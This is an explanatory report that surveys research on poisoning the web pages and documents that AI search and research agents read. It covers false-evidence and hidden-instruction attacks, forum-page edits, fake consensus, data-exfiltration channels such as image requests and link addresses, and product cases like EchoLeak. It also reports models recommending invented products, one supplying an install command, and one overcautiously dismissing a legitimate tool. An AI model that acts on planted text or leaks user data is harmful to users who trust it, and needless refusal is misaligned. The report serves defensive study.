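Other attacks in the paper show why both conditions matter. On the smallest collection, the system always retrieved texts that closely matched the question but supplied no false answer, yet only 3 percent of its answers were what the attacker wanted. Persuasive false texts that were not adapted for retrieval made up about half of what the system retrieved, and the attack succeeded 69 percent of the time.

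The headline numbers come from a setting that strongly favoured the attacker. The team planted five texts per question and the system fetched five, so on the smallest collection about 96 percent of what the model read was false. A follow-up, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), allowed the attacker only one text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks, so an attacker does not need to outnumber the genuine sources. The models in the 2024 paper are obsolete and its percentages are now mainly of historical interest, but the two conditions still apply to any system that retrieves text before answering.

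### Why private collections are a poor guide to the web

The attacker knows the exact question even in the setting Zou and colleagues call "black-box". This can be realistic for a company assistant that answers the same few questions about refunds or holidays. On the web, an attacker may guess that people will ask about apartments in a certain city, but not how they will phrase the question. A research agent makes the search wording even harder to guess because it breaks the question up and writes its own queries.

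The attacker also has less influence over ranking in a commercial search engine. The laboratory system ranked texts only by their similarity to the question, so an attacker who knew the question could write a text that was likely to be retrieved. A commercial search engine uses a ranking method that outsiders can't inspect and its owner can change. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $80 billion a year for the conventional search optimization industry, which suggests that getting a page to the top is difficult.

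Finally, the laboratory system searched only once, whereas research agents search many times. STORM, an open-source agent that writes long reports, retrieved an average of 28 different pages per question in Zhang and colleagues' tests. One false page among 28 has more competition than five false pages out of five. But repeated searching can also help the attacker. Luo and colleagues describe experiments in which an agent read a planted document early on, which changed its later queries and led it to more planted material. Repeated searching can therefore raise or lower an attack's success rate, so no fixed discount can convert a rate from a private collection into one for the web.

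This does not make private collections safe. If outsiders can add documents and the questions are predictable, the conditions are much closer to those in laboratory experiments than to those on the web.

### WARP: editing a page that agents already read

Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker may not need to know the question or outrank other pages. They gave 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and cancelling a cable subscription, to three open-source agents: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The agents wrote different queries for different questions but repeatedly retrieved the same forum threads and videos. On at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same page of user-generated content for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for 11 questions.

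An attacker who edits such a page benefits from the page's existing ranking. Zhang and colleagues call this Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP). To test it without misleading real people, they intercepted search results before the agent received them and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business whenever the results included the chosen page. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small and already old OpenAI model.

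The WARP paper's detailed results show that agents retrieved the edited page in 57 to 76 percent of runs, and that 38 to 51 percent of the reports from those runs named the invented product or business. Luo and colleagues mistakenly describe the second range as the share of reports that cited the page, as does the WARP paper's abstract.

| Agent | Retrieved the page | Cited the page | Named the invented entity | Named it, given retrieval |
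|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

For STORM, the formula correctly gives 37 percent (76.2 percent multiplied by 48.6 percent) as the share of all reports that named the invented entity. Reading 38 to 51 percent as the share of all reports affected would considerably overstate the result.

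A system can also cite a page without endorsing what an attacker wrote on it. Co-STORM cited the edited page every time it retrieved it, but named the invented entity only half the time. For a question about Mexican restaurants near Austin, its report before the attack cited a Reddit thread in support of a real restaurant. After the edit, it cited the thread for an invented restaurant, which it called highly recommended. If it had ignored the edit and kept citing the thread for the real restaurant, the citation count would have been the same, but the reader would not have been harmed.

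A report could name the restaurant without endorsing it. The researchers counted every report that contained the name, so even a warning would have counted. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, use a stricter measure and count an attack as successful only if the answer recommends what the attacker wanted. They assume, however, that the attacker's page already appears in the search results. Their success rates therefore estimate only the second factor in the formula, and multiplying them by a retrieval rate would give a lower figure.

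In a later WARP experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave Co-STORM 460 questions about medical supplements and tried to make it name a compound that doesn't exist. It retrieved the planted text in 21.5 percent of runs and named the compound in 46.5 percent of those, or 10 percent of all runs. Once it had retrieved the text, Co-STORM was nearly as likely to pass on the claim as before, but it was only about a third as likely to retrieve it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower overall rates to the greater variety of the questions. On weight-loss supplements, one of the original 11 topics, no agent retrieved its target page. Zhang and colleagues suggest that other sources, such as health authorities, dominate the results there. If so, reliable pages that rank well can protect an assistant that would otherwise repeat a planted claim.

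A real attacker would probably get lower retrieval rates, because the researchers chose each page by watching what the agent under attack retrieved, and they assumed that the edit would survive the site's moderators and reach the search engine's index. But they always put the planted words at the end, where an agent is most likely to cut them off. They did not attack commercial products, because that would have meant planting false text on the real web. They instead counted citations, and user-generated content made up 12.1 percent of those in Gemini Deep Research's reports but only 0.4 percent in OpenAI Deep Research's. A planted comment may therefore have far fewer chances to influence OpenAI's product, though an agent can read a page without citing it.

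### Is false evidence prompt injection?

The WARP text recommended something to people and gave the agents no command, yet the agents passed the recommendation on. Whether to call this prompt injection is partly a matter of definition, but the choice affects which defences people buy and which test results they trust.

Planting text that contains no instructions can reasonably be counted as prompt injection. The attacker uses the same route as in any indirect injection, harms the same person and may get the same result, so the distinction matters little to a user sent to a nonexistent restaurant. NIST groups the two kinds of attack together, and Bing's guidelines have a single section on "Prompt Injection and AI Manipulation". Instructions and evidence can also be hard to tell apart. In the Austin example, the planted sentence told diners to choose the restaurant, which is grammatically an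 instruction, yet Luo and colleagues say that WARP's text contains none. They are right that it gave the agent no orders, but a model has to work out whom a sentence is addressed to.

The case for saying no, as Willison does, starts with the model's mistake in the WARP tests, which was to believe text it was supposed to read. Luo and colleagues argue that a research agent exists to draw conclusions from outside data, so defences that keep data from acting as instructions don't help when the data is merely false.

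Experiments also suggest that planted instructions and false evidence can succeed or fail separately. On Zou and colleagues' smallest collection, the instructions succeeded 62 percent of the time and the false evidence 97 percent, although the system also retrieved the instructions less often. Chen and colleagues hid commands and false statements in the same parts of a page and found that current models were slightly more susceptible to the false statements (2.4 percent) than to the commands (0.3 percent).

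The broader definition also has trouble excluding ordinary mistakes. Zhang and colleagues mention that Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke. Nobody had planted the joke to fool an assistant. If false evidence counts as prompt injection, then either this was an injection without an attacker, or the label depends on the motives of whoever posted the joke. The term "index poisoning" handles this case better because it covers only text that someone planted to mislead. It applies to the planted restaurant but not to the joke, which was ordinary misinformation. Neither was prompt injection in the narrow sense, which is the more useful one for people building defences.

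Filters that look for commands miss false evidence, and filters that look for strange writing don't help much either. Zhang and colleagues tried three and found that the planted text was more fluent than real forum posts, so a filter that removed the oddest text would have removed the real posts first. Excluding eight sites that carry user-generated content, including Reddit, would have kept the WARP text out. This lowered Co-STORM's average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers doubt that the score reflects what readers lose when a report leaves out first-hand experience.

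Search engines' rules also differ in which pages they cover. In July 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024), Bing threatened to demote or delist sites that attempted prompt injection on its language models. Read narrowly, that rule did not cover a page that contained lies but no injected instructions. Google's current wording covers such a page if it is an attempt to deceive users or manipulate AI responses.

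Buyers face the same problem when a vendor publishes a success rate for prompt injection attacks. If the vendor tested only planted commands, a rate of zero would not show whether the assistant would accept an invented tenant satisfaction score as true.

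## What planted pages do to answers and recommendations

Planted pages can lead an AI assistant to recommend a product that doesn't exist. How often this happens depends mainly on the model and on whether the pages contain commands or false evidence. In SearchGEO, a test that Chen and colleagues ran on thirteen models in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended what the attacker wanted, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4 percent of cases. Hidden commands hardly ever worked on any of the models, but false evidence from several sources often did.

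### False evidence and hidden commands

SearchGEO uses 44 questions, eleven each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, the researchers saved a page of real Google results, invented a product or service for the attacker to promote, and replaced either the top result or the top three with false pages. The model could then search again, and searches on other subjects returned only genuine pages. The researchers gave each model every question under six kinds of attack and once with no planted pages. No model recommended the invented product in the 572 runs without planted pages, so the attacks caused the recommendations in the other runs. The researchers counted a recommendation even if the model added a caution, such as advice to consult a professional.

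| What the attacker planted | Average success, 13 models | Success on Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false statements | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A search snippet that didn't match its page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page posing as an authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three apparently independent sources that agreed | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An apparent authority and two sources citing it | 37.2% | 65.9% |
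| All six | 13.4% | 31.4% |

The first two rows differ only in the content of the hidden text. Gemini 3 Flash ignored nearly all the commands but accepted almost a fifth of the false statements. Chen and colleagues think this is because safety training teaches models to recognise and refuse explicit instructions. False evidence contains no instructions to refuse, and the model reaches the attacker's conclusion by itself.

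Success also varied with the subject of the question. The chain of an authority and its citations succeeded on 65.7 percent of the consumer technology questions and 42.0 percent of the legal ones, but on only 23.1 percent of the health questions and 18.2 percent of the finance questions. Models have probably learned a lot of standard advice about health and money, so an unknown supplement or fund would look more out of place than an unknown password manager.

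Cheaper models were usually easier to mislead than more expensive ones from the same company. Attacks succeeded 12.5 percent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 but never on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 20.1 percent of the time on DeepSeek V4 Flash but 9.1 percent on V4 Pro. Chen and colleagues worry that safety is coming to depend on how much customers pay, since those on cheap plans can't see the difference.

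The most resistant models resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini, on which 0.8 percent of attacks succeeded, searched 1.4 times per question on average and seems to have relied on what it had learned in training. That protects it from planted pages but could also make it miss genuine news. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched 4.9 times per question, more than any other model, and attacks on it still succeeded more often than attacks on GPT-5.4-mini.

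### Several sources that agree

In another test on Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted sources. One source recommending the invented product succeeded 39 percent of the time, two different sources 55 percent, and three 77 percent. Three copies of the same source did no better than one. Placing the planted pages at the top, middle or bottom of the results made no statistically significant difference, though with only 44 questions per condition, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

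People also trust a claim more, usually with good reason, when several sources that seem independent make it, but one person can write all of them. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents on a collection of 72,039 genuine pages and 770 planted ones. They kept the false claim and the number of planted pages the same while changing how well supported the claim appeared. As the apparent support improved, from bare assertions to ratings, certifications and reports, the agents became worse at recognising that the evidence was bad.

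A success rate can also miss part of the damage. Chen and colleagues scored how far each answer had moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's claim. When the citation chain did not produce a recommendation, 15.0 percent of answers had still moved noticeably towards that claim. Such an answer might improve a reader's opinion of the invented product, even though the test counted the attack as a failure.

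Asking the assistant to check its own answer is unlikely to help. On the consumer technology questions, the researchers asked each model to rate the credibility of its own answers and had GPT-5.4-mini rate them too, without telling it about the attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the misled models rated their answers 0.61 on average, while GPT-5.4-mini rated them 0.30. The two ratings were much closer when the model had resisted the attack.

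### What caution costs

A model could get a perfect score on SearchGEO by refusing to recommend anything unfamiliar, so Chen and colleagues tested whether the most resistant models were too suspicious. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini which "skill", or add-on, to install in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in ten scenarios involving high-stakes tasks such as booking travel without supervision.

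With only genuine search results, Claude Sonnet did not give a useful answer in any of the ten scenarios, and in eight it dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer every time. The researchers then planted three sources that recommended an invented skill. Claude Sonnet rejected it in all ten scenarios, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted it in all ten and supplied the command to install it. A user who ran that command could be giving a stranger's software access to their computer.

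GPT-5.4-mini made the same mistake with other products. Across OpenClaw and two similar systems, it accepted the invented skill in 17 of 18 cases, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted it in 16. Its low rate of 0.8 percent in the main test did not carry over to a different kind of recommendation.

Claude Sonnet's excessive caution was narrower. It did not wrongly reject any of the eight ordinary developer tools the researchers asked about. When they changed four of the OpenClaw scenarios so that the skill would only read information, Sonnet stopped dismissing OpenClaw but still usually failed to give a useful answer. The samples are small, but they show that a zero success rate doesn't necessarily mean a model can tell real products from fake ones. Protecting users this way could be unfair to legitimate companies with new products.

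### When genuine pages contradict the attacker

The genuine results in SearchGEO did not mention the invented products, so nothing in them directly contradicted the planted pages. Luo and colleagues tested a harder case for the attacker, in which reviewers on ordinary pages had found the product mediocre. They created 20 product categories of five invented models each. In each category, one model was clearly the best, and the attacker wanted to promote the third-best. A research agent searched in three rounds, wrote a report and named its top pick.

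Luo and colleagues carried out 3,520 runs in this closed environment, including tests of defences. Without an attacker, the agent always chose the best product. They then gave the attacker three pages and compared three approaches in well-covered categories, which had 18 ordinary pages, and thinly covered ones, which had six.

| What the three planted pages did | Target was top pick, well covered | Target was top pick, thinly covered |
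|---|---|---|
| Promoted the product directly | 0% | 6% |
| Promoted it and included an instruction to AI assistants | 5% | 1% |
| Used no instructions but influenced how the agent compared products | 16% | 28% |

Adding instructions had almost no effect, and neither rate in the second row differed significantly from the rate with no attack. The agent read the directly promotional pages in every run and cited them in at least 98 percent of its reports, but it nearly always followed the ordinary reviews instead.

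In SearchGEO, by contrast, three agreeing sources succeeded about a quarter of the time. The studies used different models and agents, which may explain some of the gap, but the contradicting reviews are probably an important reason too. If so, an attacker can more easily promote a product that nobody has reviewed than one that reviewers already know to be mediocre. The higher success rate in thinly covered categories fits this explanation.

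The material that influenced the comparison succeeded because it did not have to refute the reviews. Its effect depended heavily on the model. In product categories with little coverage, Qwen3.8-Flash chose the attacker's product in 47.5 percent of runs, Kimi K3 in 30.0 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in only 7.5 percent. DeepSeek repeated the attacker's material in every report, but the material seldom determined the ranking. Luo and colleagues conclude that recognising an advertisement and judging whether a basis for comparison is credible are separate abilities, so a model can be good at only one of them.

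### Whether more searching helps

An assistant that searches several times has more chances to discover that a page is wrong. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They wrote 300 test cases covering five risks, including misinformation, advertising and prompt injection, and ran them on 17 models. In each case they added one unreliable page to the end of the genuine results from the first search. Any later searches returned only genuine results.

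With GPT-4.1-mini, the attack succeeded in 90.5 percent of cases when the model received the results of a single search. This fell to 77.8 percent when the model could decide to search up to three times, and to 57.4 percent in a deep research system that broke the question up and reflected on what it had found. The lowest success rate the researchers highlight is 4.6 percent, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 deciding for itself when to search.

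Further searching reduced failures from prompt injection far more than failures from misinformation. GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate for prompt injection fell from 88.9 percent with a single search to 9.4 percent with the deep research system, while its failure rate for misinformation fell only from 96.7 to 77.2 percent. The misinformation concerned events after the models' training, so they could not check it against their training data, and a few more searches often failed to establish whether it was true.

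The deep research system did better largely because it used more of its allowed searches. When Dong and colleagues forced both designs to search nine times, the simpler one did better, failing 36.7 percent of the time compared with 46.2 percent for the deep research system. When the simpler design could choose how many searches to run, it stopped early and failed about twice as often. A developer could therefore gain some protection by making an assistant search more, though this would take more time and money.

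Bi and colleagues also found that letting agents search for themselves improved their final recommendations but did not consistently improve their ability to recognise bad evidence. This suggests that extra searching helps mostly by turning up better pages alongside the planted one, so it would help less on a subject where an attacker had written most of the available pages.

Assistants can also give bad answers even when no attacker is involved. Dong and colleagues asked a model 1,000 health questions with and without search, and its yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases, often towards accepting risky or unverified treatments. They describe a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed the developer's private key, and he lost about $2,500.

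### Live search products and the sellers' dilemma

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested Bing Copilot and Perplexity, which were both in public use at the time. They published 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news stories on their own website, then asked the assistants to search that site and make recommendations. Some of the pages contained text aimed at the assistants.

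When two comparable invented cameras competed, Bing normally recommended both. If one camera's page contained planted instructions, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other, mainly because it recommended the other less often. Against real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, the attack raised the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0 to 59.4 percent, slightly above the 57.9 percent for the real ones. The tests used assistants from early 2024, and planted instructions are much less effective against the newer models in SearchGEO, so these percentages are out of date.

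Nestaas and colleagues gave Bing and Perplexity four competing products and increased the number of attacking pages one at a time. At every stage, an honest seller did better by attacking too. But as more sellers attacked, the assistants recommended each product less often, so all four sellers would have been better off if none had attacked. Claude 3 Opus, which Perplexity offered as an option, often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks.

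This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both do it. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, analyzed a version with two sellers. Suppose two shops sell equally good cameras to 100 customers, who all buy what an assistant recommends. If neither shop attacks, each makes 50 sales. An attack works 60 percent of the time and costs as much as the profit on five sales. A shop that succeeds alone gets all 100 customers. If both succeed, the answers become so bad that half the customers leave and the shops share the other 50. The table shows each shop's average result in sales, minus the cost of attacking.

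| | Shop B doesn't attack | Shop B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A doesn't attack** | A: 50, B: 50 | A: 20, B: 75 |
| **Shop A attacks** | A: 75, B: 20 | A: 36, B: 36 |

If B doesn't attack, A gets 75 by attacking and 50 by holding back. If B attacks, A gets 36 by attacking and 20 by holding back. Attacking is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both attack and get 36 each, when they could have had 50 each if neither had attacked.

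Let p be the chance that an attack works (0.6 in the example), c its cost as a share of the whole market (0.05), and β the share of the market's value that remains when both attacks work (0.5). A lone attacker gets ½ + p/2 − c, and the victim gets (1 − p)/2. If both attack, each gets ½ − (1 − β)p²/2 − c.

The shops might still hold back if they compete month after month and fear retaliation. Hu considers sellers who stay honest until somebody attacks and then attack forever. They can sustain this truce only if each values next month's profit, as a fraction of this month's, at no less than

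δ* = (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

which comes to 0.64 in the example. A higher cost of attacking lowers this threshold and makes honesty easier to sustain.

Making attacks less likely to work can either discourage or encourage them. In the example, the threshold would be 0.61 if attacks worked 90 percent of the time, 0.64 at 60 percent, and 0.58 at 30 percent. A shop that valued next month's profit at 0.62 of this month's would therefore stay honest at 90 percent, attack at 60 percent, and stay honest at 30 percent. The effect varies because a defence that weakens the shop's own attack also weakens the retaliation it fears. Hu also shows that if weak attacks cost almost nothing, sellers may keep attacking however low the success rate goes. A search engine that demotes or removes sellers for any attempt, successful or not, avoids this problem because it raises the cost of attacking.

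Hu's model assumes that each seller can see whether the other has attacked. In reality, sellers see only rankings and answers, and they cannot easily retaliate against an attack they have not noticed. Hu points out that the model is therefore a best case for honesty. Fear of retaliation also would not restrain a fraudster who plans to close the shop next month, because they care very little about future profit.

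### How far the results apply to real products

Most of these experiments skip a difficult step for the attacker, getting a page in front of the assistant. Chen and colleagues made sure that the first search returned planted pages, Dong and colleagues inserted the page themselves, and Nestaas and colleagues told the assistants which website to search. The resulting rates therefore measure only how often a planted page leads to a wrong answer once it reaches the assistant. Nobody knows how often a real search would return the page.

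Nestaas and colleagues partly avoided this problem in one test. Their laboratory's GitHub page already ranked highly, and they added a claim that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. They then asked general questions about the laboratory without naming a website. Bing presented the page as the best source in all five runs, and Perplexity repeated the claim in all 23 runs in which it read the page. But few attackers have a page that already ranks highly for the question they care about, and hardly anyone else writes about a university laboratory's reliability.

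Attackers can sometimes get consumer products recommended too. Bi and colleagues describe a televised consumer investigation in March 2026 whose makers invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews and rankings of it across the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. This shows that the whole attack can work on real chatbots, but one demonstration isn't enough to estimate how often it would.

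Researchers have not run a comparable test on commercial deep research products, which are sold for longer investigations. None of the 34 studies in Luo and colleagues' survey poisoned such a product from end to end. Doing so would risk misleading real users, and Luo and colleagues suggest that vendors work with researchers to test private copies of their systems.

The artificial collections also differ from the web. Luo and colleagues' own experiment used 360 ordinary pages, all written by one language model, and a simple keyword-based search engine. They say their results show what can happen and should not be used as estimates for real products. In SearchGEO, the researchers could not retrieve the full page for about 30 percent of the genuine results and included only a short snippet, so the models had less genuine evidence to weigh against the planted pages.

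Another possible weakness of SearchGEO is that GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages, judged the answers and was one of the models under test. To check for bias, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite some of the pages and judge some of the answers. The rewritten pages changed at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's 308 results, and the two judges agreed on every answer in the sample. Such bias is therefore unlikely to explain the large differences between models.

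SafeSearch's high rates should be read with more caution. Dong and colleagues kept only test cases that had already succeeded against a small model, Qwen3-8B, so all 300 are attacks known to work, which raises the rates. They also limited the attacker to one page at the bottom of the first set of results, which could not be adapted to each model, and this lowers the rates. The size of each effect is unknown.

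Comparisons within a study are more trustworthy than the percentages it reports, because the study tested every model or attack under the same conditions. Three of the studies used different questions, models and search systems, and all three found that recent models resist planted instructions better than planted falsehoods. That finding is much more reliable than any estimate of how often assistants mislead their users.

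### Defences and the assumptions behind them

Luo and colleagues tested four defences against the instruction-free material that had worked best in their experiment. The table shows results for Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and each figure is based on 160 runs.

| Defence | Chose the best product, no attack | Chose the attacker's product, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.0% |
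| Detecting planted instructions | 100% | 20.0% |
| Discarding searches that stray from the question | 100% | 20.0% |
| Telling the agent to verify claims | 86.2% | 8.8% |
| Tagging where evidence came from | 100% | 15.0% |

The instruction detector caught every page that contained a command and never removed an ordinary page. But it missed the material that contained no instructions, and it increased the amount of text the system had to process by about 69 percent. Another defense, which discarded searches that strayed from the user's question, failed because the attacker's subject was too close to the user's. It also removed about a tenth of legitimate follow-up searches.

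**Source scoring** gives more weight to pages from sources that seem trustworthy. One method, AuthRank, scores sites by the links between them, much as Google's original ranking system did. This should help against a fake medical journal that no real site links to, but it depends on attackers being unable to plant text on high-scoring sources. An attacker who adds a comment to a popular forum, as in the WARP experiments, benefits from the forum's reputation. Source scoring also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, since a small company's first website has few links too.

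**Robust aggregation** limits how much any one page can influence the answer. RobustRAG has the model answer from each search result separately, then combines the answers. This method can guarantee that bad pages won't change the outcome if there are few enough of them. It works well for questions such as who is president of the United States, because honest pages give the same answer. Nestaas and colleagues doubt that it can work when the user wants a recommendation. If seven honest pages each recommend a different camera and three planted pages recommend the same one, the attacker's camera wins with three votes, against one for each of the others.

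The guarantee also covers only one round of searching. A planted page that a research agent reads early can influence the agent's later searches without winning a vote.

**Verification prompts** are instructions to distrust web pages and check claims before accepting them. They are easy to add, since a developer only has to put a few sentences in the system prompt, but they depend on the model acting on what it finds. Dong and colleagues found little benefit in reminding models that websites might be unreliable. Bi and colleagues found that cautionary prompts made agents check more often, but agents that had already accepted a false claim rarely rejected it later.

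Chen and colleagues tried a more detailed prompt that required two or three independent sources before the model accepted a claim. It reduced the overall attack success rate from 17.4 to 6.1 percent on MiniMax-M2.7 and from 31.4 to 24.6 percent on Gemini 3 Flash. But an attacker can meet that requirement by planting three sources, and against the citation chain, Gemini did slightly worse with the prompt than without it.

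In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the verification prompt reduced attacks more than any other defence, but largely by making the agent give fewer answers. The agent named no top pick in 12.5 percent of runs without an attack and 22.5 percent of runs with one. Even under attack, the defended agent chose the best product less often than an agent with no defence, 66.2 percent of the time compared with 73.1 percent. This may be acceptable for medical advice, where a wrong recommendation can be dangerous, but someone shopping for a vacuum cleaner would probably switch to another assistant.

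Checking each page separately can work better than a reminder. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to filter search results before the answering model saw them, which cut the success rate by about half. The filter found only 44.2 percent of the unreliable pages, and the researchers warn that they had not tried to disguise those pages. GPT-4.1-mini often identified a bad page when it only had to check pages, but relied on similar pages when answering a question. Developers can therefore use separate model calls to check pages and answer questions.

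Provenance tags record how the agent found each piece of evidence. If one website mentions an unfamiliar concept and the agent searches for it, the pages it finds will discuss that concept. Luo and colleagues' system labels these pages as coming from a single source and instructs the agent not to base its answer on them alone. This is a sensible response to false agreement, because it takes into account why the sources agree, not just how many do. When there was no attack, the system never stopped the agent from choosing the best product.

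The tags rely on an attacker's idea first reaching the agent through only one site. That happened in 21.2 percent of the attacked runs, which is why the attack success rate fell only from 20.0 to 15.0 percent. When the attacker used a second site to introduce the idea, the rate fell from 18.8 to 17.5 percent, which was not a significant difference. Luo and colleagues suggest looking for better evidence that sites are independent, such as who publishes each one, how its pages have changed and when a claim first appeared. An attacker might still get around these checks, but doing so would take more work than adding another page, and in Hu's model a higher cost of attacking always makes honesty easier to sustain.

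## How assistants with plugins leak private data

An assistant can leak private data to a stranger when it has access to the data, reads text that the stranger can influence, and can communicate with the outside world. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

A false recommendation can do harm if the assistant reads a planted page and the user believes the answer. A leak requires the assistant to read planted text, have access to private data, and be able to send that data out. Developers can therefore prevent leaks by removing either the access or the ability to send data out, without making the model better at judging what it reads.

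### The three conditions

Suppose Maya is planning a surprise party for her brother. Her assistant can read her calendar, look up recipes on the web and send messages. As a prank, the owner of a recipe site has added a line asking AI assistants to pass on their users' party plans. Maya asks for a cake recipe. The assistant reads the page, finds the party in her calendar and messages the details to the site's owner.

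Without access to the calendar, the assistant might still follow the planted line, but it would have no plans to pass on unless they appeared elsewhere in its context window. Maya could supply them herself by mentioning the surprise party when she asks for the recipe.

Maya could instead keep the calendar connected and limit the assistant to a cookbook she wrote. The site's owner would then have no way to reach the assistant. It might still message the wrong person by mistake, but no stranger could cause that by planting text.

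Finally, the assistant could keep both the calendar and the web but lose every way of sending anything out, so it could only display plain text on Maya's screen. The planted line might make it write something odd about the party, but only Maya would see it.

Each of these changes stops the leak but removes a feature Maya wanted. They don't stop other kinds of harm. An assistant that can't send anything can still give her a bad recipe, or save a planted instruction to its memory, where it remains after the session ends.

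Even when all three conditions hold, data leaks only if the model follows the planted text and carries out its instructions correctly. Better training makes a leak less likely, but removing any one of the conditions makes it impossible, even if the model follows the planted text.

The conditions apply to the assistant as a whole, so a set of plugins can be dangerous even if each one seems harmless. A calendar reader by itself can't send Maya's plans anywhere, and a recipe reader has no access to them. Willison worries that the Model Context Protocol encourages people to combine tools from different makers. The maker of one tool can't protect a user from the combination.

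A single plugin can also meet all three conditions. Willison's example is the official MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. In May 2025, researchers reported that it could read public comments that anyone might have written, open private code collections, and publish proposed changes where outsiders could see them. A mailbox plugin that can send mail also meets all three, since it gives access to the owner's private correspondence as well.

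### Why reading can also send

An assistant can leak data by opening a web page as well as by sending a message. The request for a page, like the request for a picture, includes an address that the server's owner can read. When someone searches a recipe site for lemon cake, the address usually contains the words "lemon cake", and the server can record them.

If the assistant put the date of Maya's party where the search words normally go, the site's owner could read the date in the server's records, whatever the server sent back and even if the page didn't exist. A plugin its maker calls "read-only" can therefore still send data out, because "read-only" means only that the plugin can't change anything.

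The outbound channels in public reports are of six general kinds:

- **Messages and posts.** The assistant sends an email, adds a comment or publishes a change to shared code.
- **Web requests by the assistant's tools.** The assistant opens a page or runs a search.
- **Images and previews.** The user's device, or a server working for it, requests a picture in order to display the answer.
- **Links.** The assistant shows a link that carries data in its address, and the data leaves if the user clicks.
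- **Saved files.** The assistant writes a document that contains a link or picture, and other software later requests it.
- **Running code.** The assistant runs a program that makes its own connection to the network.

A user has a fair chance of noticing an unexpected email in the sent folder. Leaks through requests for pictures and web pages are harder to notice, because these requests happen constantly during ordinary use and most products do not show them. If an assistant asks for approval before it sends a message but loads pictures without asking, data can still leak through the picture requests.

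### Reported leaks, 2023 to 2026

The table lists the main product cases in date order, with ReLeak's three flaws in one row. Researchers demonstrated all of these cases, and none of the reports describes a real theft.

| Case | Private data | How outside text entered | Outbound channel | Click needed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins, May 2023 | The user's email | A web page | A plugin's web request | No | OpenAI retired plugins in 2024 |
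| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025 | Material in Copilot's context window | An email | A loaded image | No | Fixed before the advisory |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2026 | Email, calendar details and files | A link to a real Microsoft address | A request through Bing | Yes, one | Fixed before the advisory |
| Atlassian Rovo, 2026 | Work tickets and documents | An uploaded file | A tool that opens web addresses | No, after the upload | No fix after two months, according to the finder |
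| CoSnitch, Microsoft Copilot, August 2026 | Chats and connected mail, files and calendar | A link | A transfer to an outside server | Yes, one | Fixed about eight months after the report |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, December 2026 | Work email, chats and files | An unopened email | An image, a saved file or running code | No | Fixed one to four months after the reports |

In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that two ChatGPT plugins could combine to leak a user's email. One plugin read web pages and the other gave ChatGPT access to the mailbox. Although the user had asked only about a web page, text on that page led ChatGPT to fetch private email with the mailbox plugin and send it out with the web plugin. The attack worked because a stranger's text that entered through one plugin could direct the use of the other. Greshake and colleagues had predicted this kind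 of damage a few months earlier, using mock tools.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers that can search their company's email, chats and files. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let a stranger get data out of Copilot by sending an email. Intruder's entry on the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), classes it as zero-click. The victim only had to use Copilot as usual, because Copilot's own search brought the email into the context window.

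Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June 2025. The copy in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the flaw as not exploited and already fully mitigated, with nothing for customers to do. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the company could fix the flaw for everyone at once. But customers had no update to inspect and had to rely on Microsoft's statement that the flaw was fixed.

Microsoft called the flaw "AI command injection". INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it under the standard category for command injection, in which a program fails to neutralise special elements in a command. Microsoft used the same category for SearchLeak and CoSnitch. The category fits the consequences of these flaws better than their cause, for the reasons David C gives against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection.

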